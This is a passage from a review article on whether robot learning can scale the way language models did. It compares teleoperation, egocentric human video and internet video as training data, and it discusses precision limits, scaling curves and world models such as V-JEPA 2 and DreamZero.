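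In the most direct test, Wu's team pretrained models on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of teleoperation from nine kinds of two-armed robot, then compared them on 25 physical tasks. Success rose steadily with more data across three types of robot and had not levelled off at 20,000 hours. This supports the claim that robots benefit from more data as language models did, although the largest dataset was only about seven times the smallest.

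Success rates were low, however. In the team's full test of 100 tasks on four types of robot, each model first trained on 130 demonstrations of each task, then had 15 attempts per task on each robot, with a limit of three minutes. The team's best model succeeded in 16.9% of attempts, against 13.0% for π0.5. On one robot, the best model completed one task every time and failed many others every time. Robots that fail this often can't start a flywheel, because nobody would pay for their work.

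Xiaomi's engineers trained a model of five billion parameters on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. On the two smaller datasets, the error on new recordings first fell and then rose, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its training data. On the two larger ones, the error kept falling. Bryant and Liu's formula describes this effect, which appeared here with as much as 5,000 hours of data. Varying the model's size between 2.6 and 10.5 billion parameters made less difference, and the engineers concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

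By contrast, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which describes a predecessor of GEN-1, includes the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". GEN-0 learned from 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company fitted a formula in which the error in predicting the next action falls as the number of recordings grows. If the formula holds, more data would still improve the model, so the heading makes sense only as a claim that the company can now collect the data it needs. Prediction error is an imperfect guide to whether a robot finishes its task, though Xiaomi's team found that its better-pretrained models succeeded more often on real robots.

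Total hours don't measure how varied the recordings are. The earlier experiment with handheld grippers found that new places and objects helped far more than extra repetitions in familiar ones. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its result as a power law in the number of environments and objects. This is a reason for optimism about Goldberg's gap, because a small, varied dataset could be as useful as a large, repetitive one. But varied data is harder to collect, since recording in a thousand kitchens takes more organisation than recording for a thousand hours in one.

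Xu and colleagues studied a need that variety doesn't meet, which is precision. In a simulator, they trained a robot arm to push a square peg into a hole, to stack narrow blocks and to roll a ball through a target. For each task they changed the margin for error and the number of demonstrations, in more than 100 training runs. The failure rate F fell as a power of the number of demonstrations N:

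$$F = k\,N^{-\gamma}$$

The exponent γ depended heavily on the margin. For the peg, it was 0.72 when the gap between peg and hole was 10 millimetres and 0.19 when the gap was 4 millimetres. At those exponents, halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with the wider gap and about 38 times as many with the narrower one.

They then asked how many demonstrations a robot needs to reach a fixed success rate at a margin of P millimetres, and fitted

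$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c}+n$$

where m, n and c are constants. As P shrinks towards c, the required number of demonstrations grows without limit, so no dataset would let the robot work at a tighter margin than c. For the peg, c was about 2.4 millimetres. Many factory jobs need much finer work than that.

Giving the robot a wrist camera or better demonstrations to copy lowered c, however, so the limit wasn't a property of the task. A factory that needs more precision might therefore gain more from a new sensor than from another thousand demonstrations, which favours Goldberg's mixture of learning and engineering. The experiments were all simulated, so the exact constants will probably not carry over to physical robots. Each point on the curves also came from a single training run, and some of the demonstration counts were extrapolated.

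### Will data solve robotics?

These findings bear on a debate that Goldberg moderated at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, three months before his editorial appeared. The question was whether data would solve robotics and automation. *Science Robotics* published a written version, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), on the same day as the editorial. The positions below come from *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, an account by MIT CSAIL, where three of the speakers work.

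Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for learning from data. Rus said that physics models work well in controlled settings but fail outside them. Nobody has equations that describe laundry or a human co-worker, so a robot must learn about both from experience. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, a behaviour that engineers used to program by hand. Both compared robotics with sailing ships and combustion engines, which people built long before they could explain them.

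Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling worried about safety, because a system that nobody understands may work until it suddenly fails. Billard argued that language had plentiful data, while robots have little data, imperfect simulators and an unlimited variety of tasks, so scaling without any underlying structure would produce brittle machines. Park added that engineers can use known principles of motion and force to decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for combining mathematical models with learning from data, citing robots trained only on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physical model could have predicted.

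The two sides were partly answering different questions. Tedrake's apples are evidence that data can teach skills that nobody knows how to program. Kaelbling could accept that and still doubt whether such a robot is safe to leave alone with a patient. Among later measurements, Wu's rising curve favours Rus and Tedrake, while the precision results favour Billard and Park, at least for fine assembly. Tedrake himself expects robotics to need both data and models, and thinks that solving robotics may take decades.

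Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of methods for sharing models or data between robots by where the main work remained on a new machine. None fell under safe stopping and recovery from failure, a gap that neither approach has filled. Ambi's machines and Waymo's cars depend on people for these tasks. If robots can't do them themselves, each new robot adds to the human labour that the flywheel was supposed to save.

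Paxton used to favour engineered modules but now thinks data will eventually solve robotics. He credits cheaper equipment, including handheld grippers that let people record a task without a robot. He still expects human demonstrations to reach a limit, after which robots will have to improve by practising on their own.

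## Can people wearing cameras and sensors supply the missing data?

Some of the people who record tasks for robots hold a gripper shaped like a robot's. Others wear a camera on their heads while they cook, sew or repair things, which produces egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Wearing a camera requires no robot and barely slows the work, but the video has no action labels, so software has to estimate them.

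### From a hand to a robot's joints

In *EgoScale* (February 2026), Zheng, Niu and colleagues, mostly from Nvidia, turned 20,854 hours of first-person video into training examples for a robot whose hands have 22 joints each.

The conversion starts with the camera. When the cook leans forward, the whole kitchen shifts in the picture, and a program that looked only at the picture could mistake a moving head for a moving hand. Software called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) calculates where the camera was in the room and which way it pointed in each frame. Another program estimates the positions of 21 points on each hand relative to the camera. Combining the two gives the wrist's position in the room:

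$$W_t = T_t\,H_t$$

H_t is the wrist's position and rotation as seen from the camera at moment t, and T_t is the camera's own position and rotation in the room. The action label is the wrist's movement since the start of the clip:

$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1}\,W_t$$

Suppose the cook's wrist moves from 40 to 45 centimetres in front of the camera while the cook leans forward 10 centimetres. The wrist has advanced only 5 centimetres relative to the camera but 15 relative to the room, and that is how far a robot standing still would have to reach.

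The fingers need a separate step, called retargeting, because a robot's hand has different joints from a human one. For each frame, an optimisation program searches for the 22 joint angles that best reproduce the shape of the cook's hand without bending any joint further than the robot can. The result has the same form as a teleoperation example, except that the cook has no motor readings, so the model gets a placeholder instead of the robot's current state.

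All of these estimates contain errors, and research groups disagree about how far to trust them. *UniWAM* (2026) combined about 5,000 hours of human recordings with about 5,000 hours of robot data, but the part of the model that outputs movements learned only from the robot data, because the human labels were too imprecise. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper from Physical Intelligence, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues used wrist movements from human video but left out the grip, since it is hard to tell how far open a hand is while it handles an object. The model learned from robot data when to close the robots' simple grippers.

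Robots with fingers perform worse when their training data leaves out the grip. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on wrist movements alone, it did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Labels for fingertip positions helped on some tasks, and joint angles gave the most consistent results.

Even good labels describe what a robot might do, but the real robot has its own cameras, arms and motors, so the team added a small set of matched data. People and a teleoperated robot carried out 344 tabletop tasks with the same cameras in the same positions, and the people wore the trackers and gloves that operators use to steer the robot. Each task had about 30 human recordings and 5 robot ones, for a total of roughly 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The model trained on these after pretraining and before it practised any particular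 job.

### What the extra hours bought

To measure the value of the video alone, Zheng and colleagues left out the matched data and pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They then trained each one further on the same robot demonstrations of five tasks, usually 100 per task. The robot had to roll up a shirt, sort cards, move fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and use a syringe to move liquid from one tube to another. Average task completion rose steadily, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

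Those scores include partial credit. Picking up the tongs earns 0.4 even if the fruit stays where it is, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. Still, all five models had the same robot demonstrations, so the improvement must have come from the video. The models trained on 1,000 and 2,000 hours of video also began to memorise their training data, a problem that the larger datasets prevented.

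Adding the matched data produced the best results. It mattered most when the team gave the robot a single demonstration of a new task, along with 100 human demonstrations for each object. With both the large-scale pretraining and the matched data, the robot scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles, while models that lacked either one failed. The matched recordings included other kinds of folding, so the shirt task was less new than it may seem. The pretraining also raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks the team tried with a Unitree G1 robot with three-fingered hands.

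### A line that has to bend

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted hand movements in 2,000 egocentric recordings that it had not seen. Plotted against the logarithm of the training hours, the error fell along an almost perfect line:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that can't be right, because the formula would then give an L of about −0.006 at 20,000 hours, and L is a squared error, which can't be negative. Rounding in the two constants is too small to explain this. D is probably meant to be in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by 0.0021.

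Even so, the line reaches zero when ln(D) is 8, at about 3 million hours. No amount of video would let a model predict exactly what a person will do next, so the line must bend before then. Five measurements between 1,000 and 20,000 hours can't show where. Generalist AI fitted a different curve to its GEN-0 model, a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

D_c and α are constants. This curve flattens as D grows and never reaches zero. A power law that passes through 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000 stays within 3% of the straight line between those points. But at a million hours it predicts an error of 0.008, while the line predicts 0.003. Formulas that fit today's measurements about equally well therefore predict errors at a million hours that differ by a factor of 2.5.

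### Reliable at a few jobs

Generalist has gone furthest in training on recordings of people. It pretrained its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, on half a million hours of data from low-cost wearable devices. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. The overall success rates that Generalist quotes match the averages of the rates it gives for three tasks.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
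|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

These are the company's own tests on tasks it chose, and it acknowledges that other tasks it attempted did not reach 99%. The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearer evidence for human data because it compares the same kind of model with and without pretraining. The rise to 99% has several possible causes, since GEN-1 had more data and computing power but also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model.

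The drop in the robot data needed is as striking as the success rates. Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that GEN-0 did best with more than 550 hours of task-specific recordings. If one hour is now enough, customers could put robots to work on narrow jobs without a long period of teleoperation, as Goldberg's data flywheel requires. The company also reports that GEN-1 packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row, which would be almost impossible for a robot that failed once in every hundred attempts.

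*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, from July 2026, adds a test on tasks that somebody else designed. Its handheld grippers avoid much of the guesswork because they track their own movement and resemble the gripper on the robot. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, is also exploring handheld grippers, alongside simulation and teleoperation. However, Kareer and colleagues point out that people find it hard to work naturally while holding the grippers.

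Xiaomi's engineers tested four household jobs, such as tidying shoes and packing a bag, in homes that were new to the robot. The robot succeeded 26% of the time without any pretraining on movements, 53% with about 2,500 hours of it and 75% with about 20,000. Doubling the pretraining from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added only 6 percentage points. The engineers also tested the final model, pretrained on 100,000 hours, on RoboDojo, a benchmark with more than 40 simulated tasks. Its average score of 20.07 beat the previous best of 13.07, but it completed just 13.93% of its attempts. It completed 18.83% on tasks that demand precision and 3.58% on open-ended instructions.

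A simulator can cause failures, so the RoboDojo result may understate the robot's ability. Even so, the gap between 99% on a job the robot has practised and 14% across tasks chosen to be difficult is wide. Human recordings now seem able to supply much of what a robot needs to master a simple job quickly, but they have not yet produced anything like the general competence that language models got from text.

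### Will stronger models stop learning from people?

Levine predicts that data of this kind will become less useful as models improve. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he calls it surrogate data, a category that includes simulation, human video and recordings from handheld grippers. A spork is meant to be both a spoon and a fork and does neither job well, and he thinks surrogate data is similarly meant to be both cheap and realistic.

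He first argues that a recording of a person helps a robot only if it shows something the robot could also do. The cook might steady the jug with a little finger, which a gripper with two jaws cannot copy. The model must also apply the human example to the robot. A weak model may do this because it doesn't distinguish a hand from a gripper. A stronger model can tell them apart and learn one set of behaviour for videos of people and another for robots, in which case less of the human data helps the robot.

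Engineers can hide the difference, for example by drawing a robot arm over the human one in each frame. Levine objects that this removes information from the model and so loses some of the ability that made it worth using. People also have to design the correspondence between hand and gripper, and he expects such designs to become bottlenecks as data and computing power grow. He concludes that surrogate data can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it. In the comments, he acknowledged that many readers thought the essay was either obviously right or obviously wrong, in about equal numbers.

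One reader reasonably objected that a language model can easily tell French from English but still uses what it learned in one when it answers in the other. So a model that distinguishes people from robots doesn't have to keep its knowledge of them separate. Another reader argued that the essay leaves out the practical question of how much real data is enough, since tennis players train mostly in drills, not matches.

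Levine is also a co-author of the Physical Intelligence paper from December 2025, which tests something close to his prediction. Kareer and colleagues started with π0.5 and looked for situations that appeared in human recordings but not in their robot data. For example, the robot had practised putting eggs into cartons, but only the human recordings showed people sorting them by colour. The team trained the model on equal parts human data and the most similar robot data. Sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. Each task needed three to five hours of human recordings.

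The team then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on different amounts of varied robot data. Models with none of it, or with a quarter of the full variety, gained nothing from the human recordings. The gains became large at three quarters and grew again when the pretraining included other kinds of robots. The models' representations of human and robot recordings formed separate clusters when pretraining was less varied, and these clusters overlapped when it was more varied.

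The overlap grew instead of shrinking, but this doesn't refute the essay, because the experiment changed the variety of the training data and not the model's size. A much larger model might still separate people from robots. The result supports Levine's conclusion that human data is a supplement, since it helped only after extensive training on robots. On a table-clearing task, data from the target robot produced a score of 65%, compared with 25% for human data alone. Data from a different model of robot also helped less than the target robot's own, which suggests that human data is similar to data from another unfamiliar robot for this purpose.

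### Human and robot data compared hour for hour

If human data is only a supplement, the same number of hours of robot data should be more useful. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric video and an identical one on 5,000 hours of data from many kinds of robot. Both models learned to predict the coming video frames as well as the movements. Each model then trained on the same 1,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks, and the team measured how accurately it predicted the robot's movements in recordings it had not seen.

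| Pretraining (5,000 hours) | Error on the 15 practised tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Training on human video and training on robot data gave similar errors on the practised tasks, but on new tasks the error was about 20% lower after human video. Adding more human video kept reducing the error on new tasks, whereas the error stayed near 0.025 however much robot data the team added.

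Variety is the most likely reason. Human recordings covered more rooms, objects and kinds of action, while the robots mostly worked at fixed stations on scripted tasks. People are also faster. In 100-hour samples, people made about 45,000 movements and robots only 8,000, so equal hours of recording gave more than five times as many human examples. Comparing equal numbers of movements would probably narrow the gap.

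Ma and colleagues report that a real robot pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, against 40% and 0% for the baseline. But the baseline had no pretraining on either human or robot data, so these figures show that pretraining on human video is better than no pretraining. They compared human video with robot data only on prediction error.

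*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) fills some of that gap by measuring task success on the RoboTwin benchmark. Human pretraining beat robot pretraining at every size from 500 to 5,000 hours. In unfamiliar scenes, a model with 1,000 hours of human data succeeded 48.2% of the time, compared with 45.6% for one with 5,000 hours of robot data. An hour of human recording was therefore at least as useful as five hours of teleoperation in that test. This is strong evidence against ranking data by how closely its source resembles a robot. It is compatible with the Physical Intelligence result for table clearing, because the 5,000 hours in *HumanScale* came from many different machines, and some of that robot data was therefore surrogate data too by Levine's standard.

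It is less clear what the robots learn from people. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 versions of a robot model and compared them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. They used 2,271 hours of human video in two ways. Training on descriptions of the videos written by a vision-language model helped robots cope with new tasks, follow instructions and recognise objects that were missing from the robot data. Training on short codes that software produced by compressing the motion in the videos brought no significant benefit once the team had plenty of robot data.

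Some of the value of human video may therefore come from what it teaches about objects and instructions. That fits the earlier argument about text, since a written description is again a person's or a model's selection of what matters in a scene. But Lin and colleagues did not try detailed hand tracking, which they say may prove valuable and which Zheng and colleagues found essential for fingers. None of the additional data Lin and colleagues tested, from people or from other robots, significantly changed performance on tasks the robot had already practised.

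### When human data did nothing

Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *EgoVerse*. Their consortium collected 1,362 hours of recordings from 2,087 people and tested human data on three kinds of robot in different laboratories. Training on human and robot data together improved performance by up to 30%, but one robot got worse at bagging groceries. The team suspects that its body forced it to move differently from the people in the recordings.

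The team then separated varied human data, from many people and places, from matched data, in which people did the robot's task in the robot's own setting. Eight hours of varied data produced no significant gain, and neither did matched data alone, but combining the two helped. Two hours of matched data were enough to make two hours of varied data useful, and the benefit grew as the varied data increased to eight hours.

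This looks like Levine's overlap on a small scale, because the varied recordings helped only when something connected them to the robot. The result appears to conflict with the EgoScale experiment, in which video improved performance without any matched data. The difference is most likely due to the amount of data. Zheng and colleagues used thousands of hours and a large pretrained model, while Punamiya and colleagues used eight hours and a much smaller model. Thousands of hours of varied work will probably include some that resembles the robot's task, but eight hours may not.

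The Physical Intelligence experiments used only a few hours of human data and no special matching step, but people recorded the same tasks as in the test, in the same setting, and kept their hands in view of the camera. Punamiya and colleagues would probably count much of that data as matched. Across these experiments, human data helped when there was a lot of it or when it was closely related to the robot's job, and the best results came from having both. EgoScale's matched set took only 54 hours to record, so matching adds little work to a large project, though someone has to repeat it for each new type of robot.

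### What the recordings cost

Public collections of human recordings are already far larger than those of robot data. The table uses figures collected by Ma and colleagues.

| Collection | Contents | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | teleoperated robot arms | 350 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 60 pooled robot datasets | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ego4D | daily life of 931 people wearing cameras | 3,670 |
| Egocentric-100K | 14,228 workers with head-mounted cameras, mostly in factories | 100,405 |
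| HumanNet | web video of people, mostly egocentric | 1,000,000 |

Even a cheap teleoperation station costs about $20,000, whereas a camera can record somebody who is already at work. Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week in November 2025. At that rate, collecting the 876 million hours in Goldberg's 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years. But about 440,000 people recording 2,000 hours each could do it in one year. Their payroll would be enormous, but unlike the equivalent robots, these workers already exist.

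Such a total would mean little if the recordings were repetitive. The workers in Egocentric-100K contributed about seven hours each, less than one shift, and factory workers repeat the same tasks many times. Punamiya and colleagues found that, beyond a moderate amount of data, recording more in the same rooms did little to reduce prediction error, while recording in new rooms continued to reduce it. The useful supply of human data therefore depends on how many different kitchens and workshops people will allow cameras into.

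Developers also have to process the recordings by removing duplicates, protecting the privacy of people who appear in them, estimating hand movements and describing each action. Ma and colleagues regard this as computing work that machines can handle and that only has to be done once. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* supports that view, reporting that software wrote descriptions for more than 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks. People still had to divide another 1,000 hours and label them with the kind of instructions a robot's owner would give. Large volumes of data are also expensive to move, and Generalist AI had to lay dedicated internet lines to upload its recordings.

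Better labels usually make collection harder. *Ego4WAM* (2026) notes that recordings closely matching the robot's tasks transfer more easily but impose stricter requirements on the people who make them. It arranges egocentric data in a pyramid, with each recording at the highest level its labels can reliably support. Demonstrations matched to a robot are at the top, with video that has usable hand movements below them. The base is video that shows people at work but has no action labels good enough to train on.

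## Can internet video stand in for robot data?

Most online video belongs at the base of that pyramid. But it already exists and costs little to copy, so it is the closest thing robotics has to the text that language models learned from.

### How much there is

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, roughly a third of his 100,000-year gap. The real total is probably several times larger. TheWrap's *YouTube Celebrates 20 Billion Videos Uploaded for 20th Anniversary* (2025) gives the company's count of 20 billion uploads, and RedShark News' *youtube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy* puts the median length at 64 seconds. If every video lasted 64 seconds, they would total about 40,000 years, and the long ones must raise that a good deal. New uploads also add more than 30,000 years of video a year.

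Much internet video is useless to a robot. For *Dialing for Videos* (2023), McGrady, Zheng and colleagues drew a random sample of YouTube videos and sorted part of it by hand. According to *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), a summary by one of the team, nearly 30% of the hand-sorted videos were about video games, and the sample also contained slideshows, class lectures and recorded Zoom meetings. Still, if only 1% of Goldberg's 35,000 years of video showed hands at work, that would be 350 years, about six times the recordings behind GEN-1.

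### What a clip leaves out

A YouTube clip of the cook pouring water doesn't record the commands sent to the cook's muscles or what the cook's fingers felt, such as the jug getting lighter as it emptied.

It doesn't fix distances either. A camera with focal length f turns a point at position (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance from the lens, into a point on a flat picture:

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z},\qquad y = \frac{fY}{Z}$$

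In flat video, a small jug nearby looks the same as a jug twice the size at twice the distance. Software can guess the scale from the usual size of a hand, but a 5% error places a hand 60 centimetres from the camera 3 centimetres from its true position. Goldberg considers recovering exact finger and object motion from flat video a grand challenge that nobody expects to solve in the foreseeable future.

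### Estimating the motion from pixels

The most direct remedy is to estimate the movement and use the estimate as an action label, as Zheng's team did with head-mounted cameras. This is harder with web clips because the lens is unknown, the footage cuts between angles, and the camera is often across the room with the cook's body blocking its view of the jug.

A less ambitious method tracks marked points across the picture without converting them into hand positions. In *Point Tracking Improves World Action Models* (2026), researchers pretrained a model on DROID's robot videos, leaving out the action labels, then gave it 50 demonstrations of each real task. Its average success rate was 57.5%, compared with 10.0% without the video. The gains were largest for pushing a tomato and cooking soup, while inserting a peg remained difficult. Because the videos showed robots, this was an easier test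 than learning from YouTube videos would be.

### Inferring the action between two frames

Another approach gives up on measuring the movement and lets a model invent its own vocabulary for it. Suppose one frame shows the cook's jug upright and the next shows it tilted. One network, the inverse model, sees both frames and compresses the difference into a short code. A second network, the forward model, sees only the first frame and the code, and has to predict the second frame. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) writes this as

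$$z_t = I(s_t, s_{t+1}),\qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = s_t + F(s_t, z_t)$$

Here s_t is a description of frame t, z_t is the code, I is the inverse model and F is the forward model. Training reduces the error in the predicted frame, so the code comes to hold whatever the forward model could not predict without it, such as "the jug tilts". Engineers call the code a latent action.

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) applied this to robots. The inverse model first labels every pair of frames in a video collection with a code. A vision-language model then learns to predict the code from the current image and an instruction such as "pour the water". Finally, the vision-language model learns which motor commands to use from a small set of robot demonstrations.

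The weakness is that the training has no signal for which changes matter. Steam, a passing cat and a shaking camera all alter the next frame. A code with enough capacity could even store the whole next frame without isolating anything useful about action.

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, tested the idea on ordinary YouTube videos. To limit how much information the codes could hold, they added noise to them or penalised large values. They also tried the usual method, which allows only a fixed list of codes, but it could not represent something as complex as a man walking into the scene. To check whether the codes simply contained the next frame, they spliced unrelated videos together. The prediction error at least doubled at the cuts, so the codes did not. They also applied the code for a man moving left to a ball in flight, and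 the ball began to move left.

That is impressive, but the codes describe motion at some place in the picture, relative to the camera, because YouTube videos don't share a single body whose joints a model could learn. The team therefore needed labelled DROID recordings to train a small converter from robot commands to codes. With the converter, the model could plan how to move a real arm to a chosen position, a task that did not involve picking anything up. It did this about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC, a model trained with known actions, but less well than the best specialised system.

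*WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) gives a better idea of how much robot data such codes can save. On a simulated tabletop benchmark, a model with latent actions succeeded 53.9% of the time using a tenth of the labelled demonstrations. The same kind of model without latent actions succeeded 18.1% of the time with that tenth and 54.2% with all the demonstrations. When both had all the demonstrations, the model with latent actions still led by 21 percentage points. However, Lin and colleagues found no significant benefit from such codes once they had plenty of robot data. Their robot data was probably far broader than one benchmark's demonstrations, which would leave less for the codes to add.

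A method called VPT reverses the order. It first trains the inverse model on recordings with known actions, then uses that model to label raw video (*DynaSlots*, 2026). OpenAI developed VPT for Minecraft, where every player presses the same keys, so a label inferred from one player's video is valid for any other. A cook and a robot don't share a set of controls, so an action inferred from a cook's video can't be used directly as a command for a robot.

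### Learning how scenes change

A world model separates learning what happens in the world from learning what one's own actions do. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this approach. The team, from Meta's FAIR laboratory and including LeCun, trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the network predict an abstract description of the missing parts, a method LeCun proposed to handle unpredictable detail.

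They then froze that network and trained another, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of DROID recordings. It learned to predict the description of the next frame from the current frame and an action. Each frame came with seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening, and the change in those numbers between frames served as the action. The footage therefore had action labels in the usual sense. The team calls it "unlabeled" only because they ignored task names, rewards and whether the attempt had succeeded.

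To give the robot a job, a person supplies a photograph of the result. The computer then looks for the actions that minimise

$$E(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,z)-z_g\rVert_1$$

P is the scene the model predicts after those actions, given the gripper's state s and the current scene z. z_g is the scene in the photograph. The computer samples 800 candidates, samples again near the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out only the first action before the search starts again. Each search took 16 seconds.

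The team used robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID and made ten attempts at each task in each one. They compared the results with Octo, a 2024 robot model pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then trained on all of DROID.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
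| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are strong results for 62 hours of robot data, but the figures are rough. V-JEPA 2-AC scored higher at placing boxes than at grasping them, even though a robot can't place a box without gripping it. People also helped the model with pick-and-place by supplying two extra photographs of intermediate stages, because its errors build up over long plans. The engineers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

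The same experiments suggest that hours of video aren't what matters most. Nvidia's Cosmos model was trained on 20 million hours, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2, and the team trained it further on DROID. It failed every attempt to pick up and place an object, in a laboratory where V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of attempts with cups and 50% with boxes. Cosmos generates detailed video and needed four minutes for each action, even after the team cut its search to 80 candidates, so the method of prediction mattered more than the amount of video.

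### Imagining the video, then moving

DreamZero, from Nvidia, does without the slow search. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started with Wan2.1, a video generator of 14 billion parameters that had learned from web video, and trained it to output the coming frames and the robot's movements together. In simplified form, the model learns

$$p(\text{video},\text{action}\mid\text{past}) = p(\text{video}\mid\text{past})\times p(\text{action}\mid\text{past},\text{video})$$

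Web video can teach the first factor, but the second, an inverse model, needs robot data. The team supplied about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 places such as homes, shops and offices, which is at most a twentieth of what leading robot models use.

In new places with new objects, DreamZero completed an average of 39.5% of the steps on ten tasks that were absent from its training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. The best vision-language-action model completed 16.3%, even though it had been pretrained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Models without that pretraining scored below 1% when trained on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they overstate how often the models succeeded. On a different robot arm, DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5% of its attempts.

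DreamZero usually failed because the video it imagined showed a wrong plan, which the robot then carried out accurately. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video generators would directly make better robots. A version built on a smaller generator, with 5 billion parameters, supports this. It made 21% progress on simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the larger model. But every version of DreamZero began with web video, so the experiments can't separate the value of the video from the value of predicting video and movement together.

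The team also filmed people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks. Adding 12 minutes of this video, without action labels, raised progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%. The 16-point gain is large for so little video, but its uncertainty is about 13 points, because the two scores had standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points. The video also showed the same tasks used in the test, which YouTube clips would do only by chance.

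The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that Orca, a more recent model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), learned from 125,000 hours of video without action labels and matched π0.5 on five manipulation tasks. π0.5 had learned from a great deal of labelled robot data, so a tie is a good result for raw video. A robot still needs some labelled data to connect the video to its own motors. Five tasks is also a small sample, given how widely success varied between tasks in Wu's tests.

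### Does more video keep helping?

More text reliably lowered language models' error, but the results for video are mixed. When Assran and colleagues increased their training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by 1.0 point. Selecting the more relevant scenes from a large YouTube collection raised accuracy by 1.4 points, so discarding less relevant video helped at least as much as adding more. They also drew 32% of their training examples from 134,000 hours of tutorials and only 19% from a general YouTube collection about ten times larger.

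Garrido and colleagues found that more YouTube video improved their model's predictions but had no clear effect on how well it controlled the arm. For navigation, *OpenNWM* (2026) reports that using all of its unlabelled video instead of a quarter cut the prediction error by 6.08%. If the error fell toward zero as a power law, the exponent would be about 0.045, and halving the error would take more than four million times as much video. The improvement is slow, although two points are too few to fit a curve and some of the error is surely unavoidable.

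Results from other experiments look much better. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), a robot model also learned to predict what would happen next in Ego4D's first-person video. Success in unfamiliar situations rose consistently with the amount of video, but adding video beat training on robot data alone only after the footage was filtered for steady motion and visible hands. *Learning from Failure* (2026) reports success of 52.0% with no human video, 60.0% with half of its human video and 85.3% with all of it. Pretraining on DROID's robot recordings instead gave 61.3%.

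The gains may have differed because of what the videos showed. The experiments with steep gains used footage of people handling everyday things, while those with shallow gains used general YouTube clips or navigation footage. But the experiments also measured different things, and reaching for an empty point in space may be too easy to reveal what a model learned from YouTube. Ye and colleagues say that evidence for scaling laws in models like theirs is still lacking. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about robot learning in general in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*.

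### What the picture doesn't show

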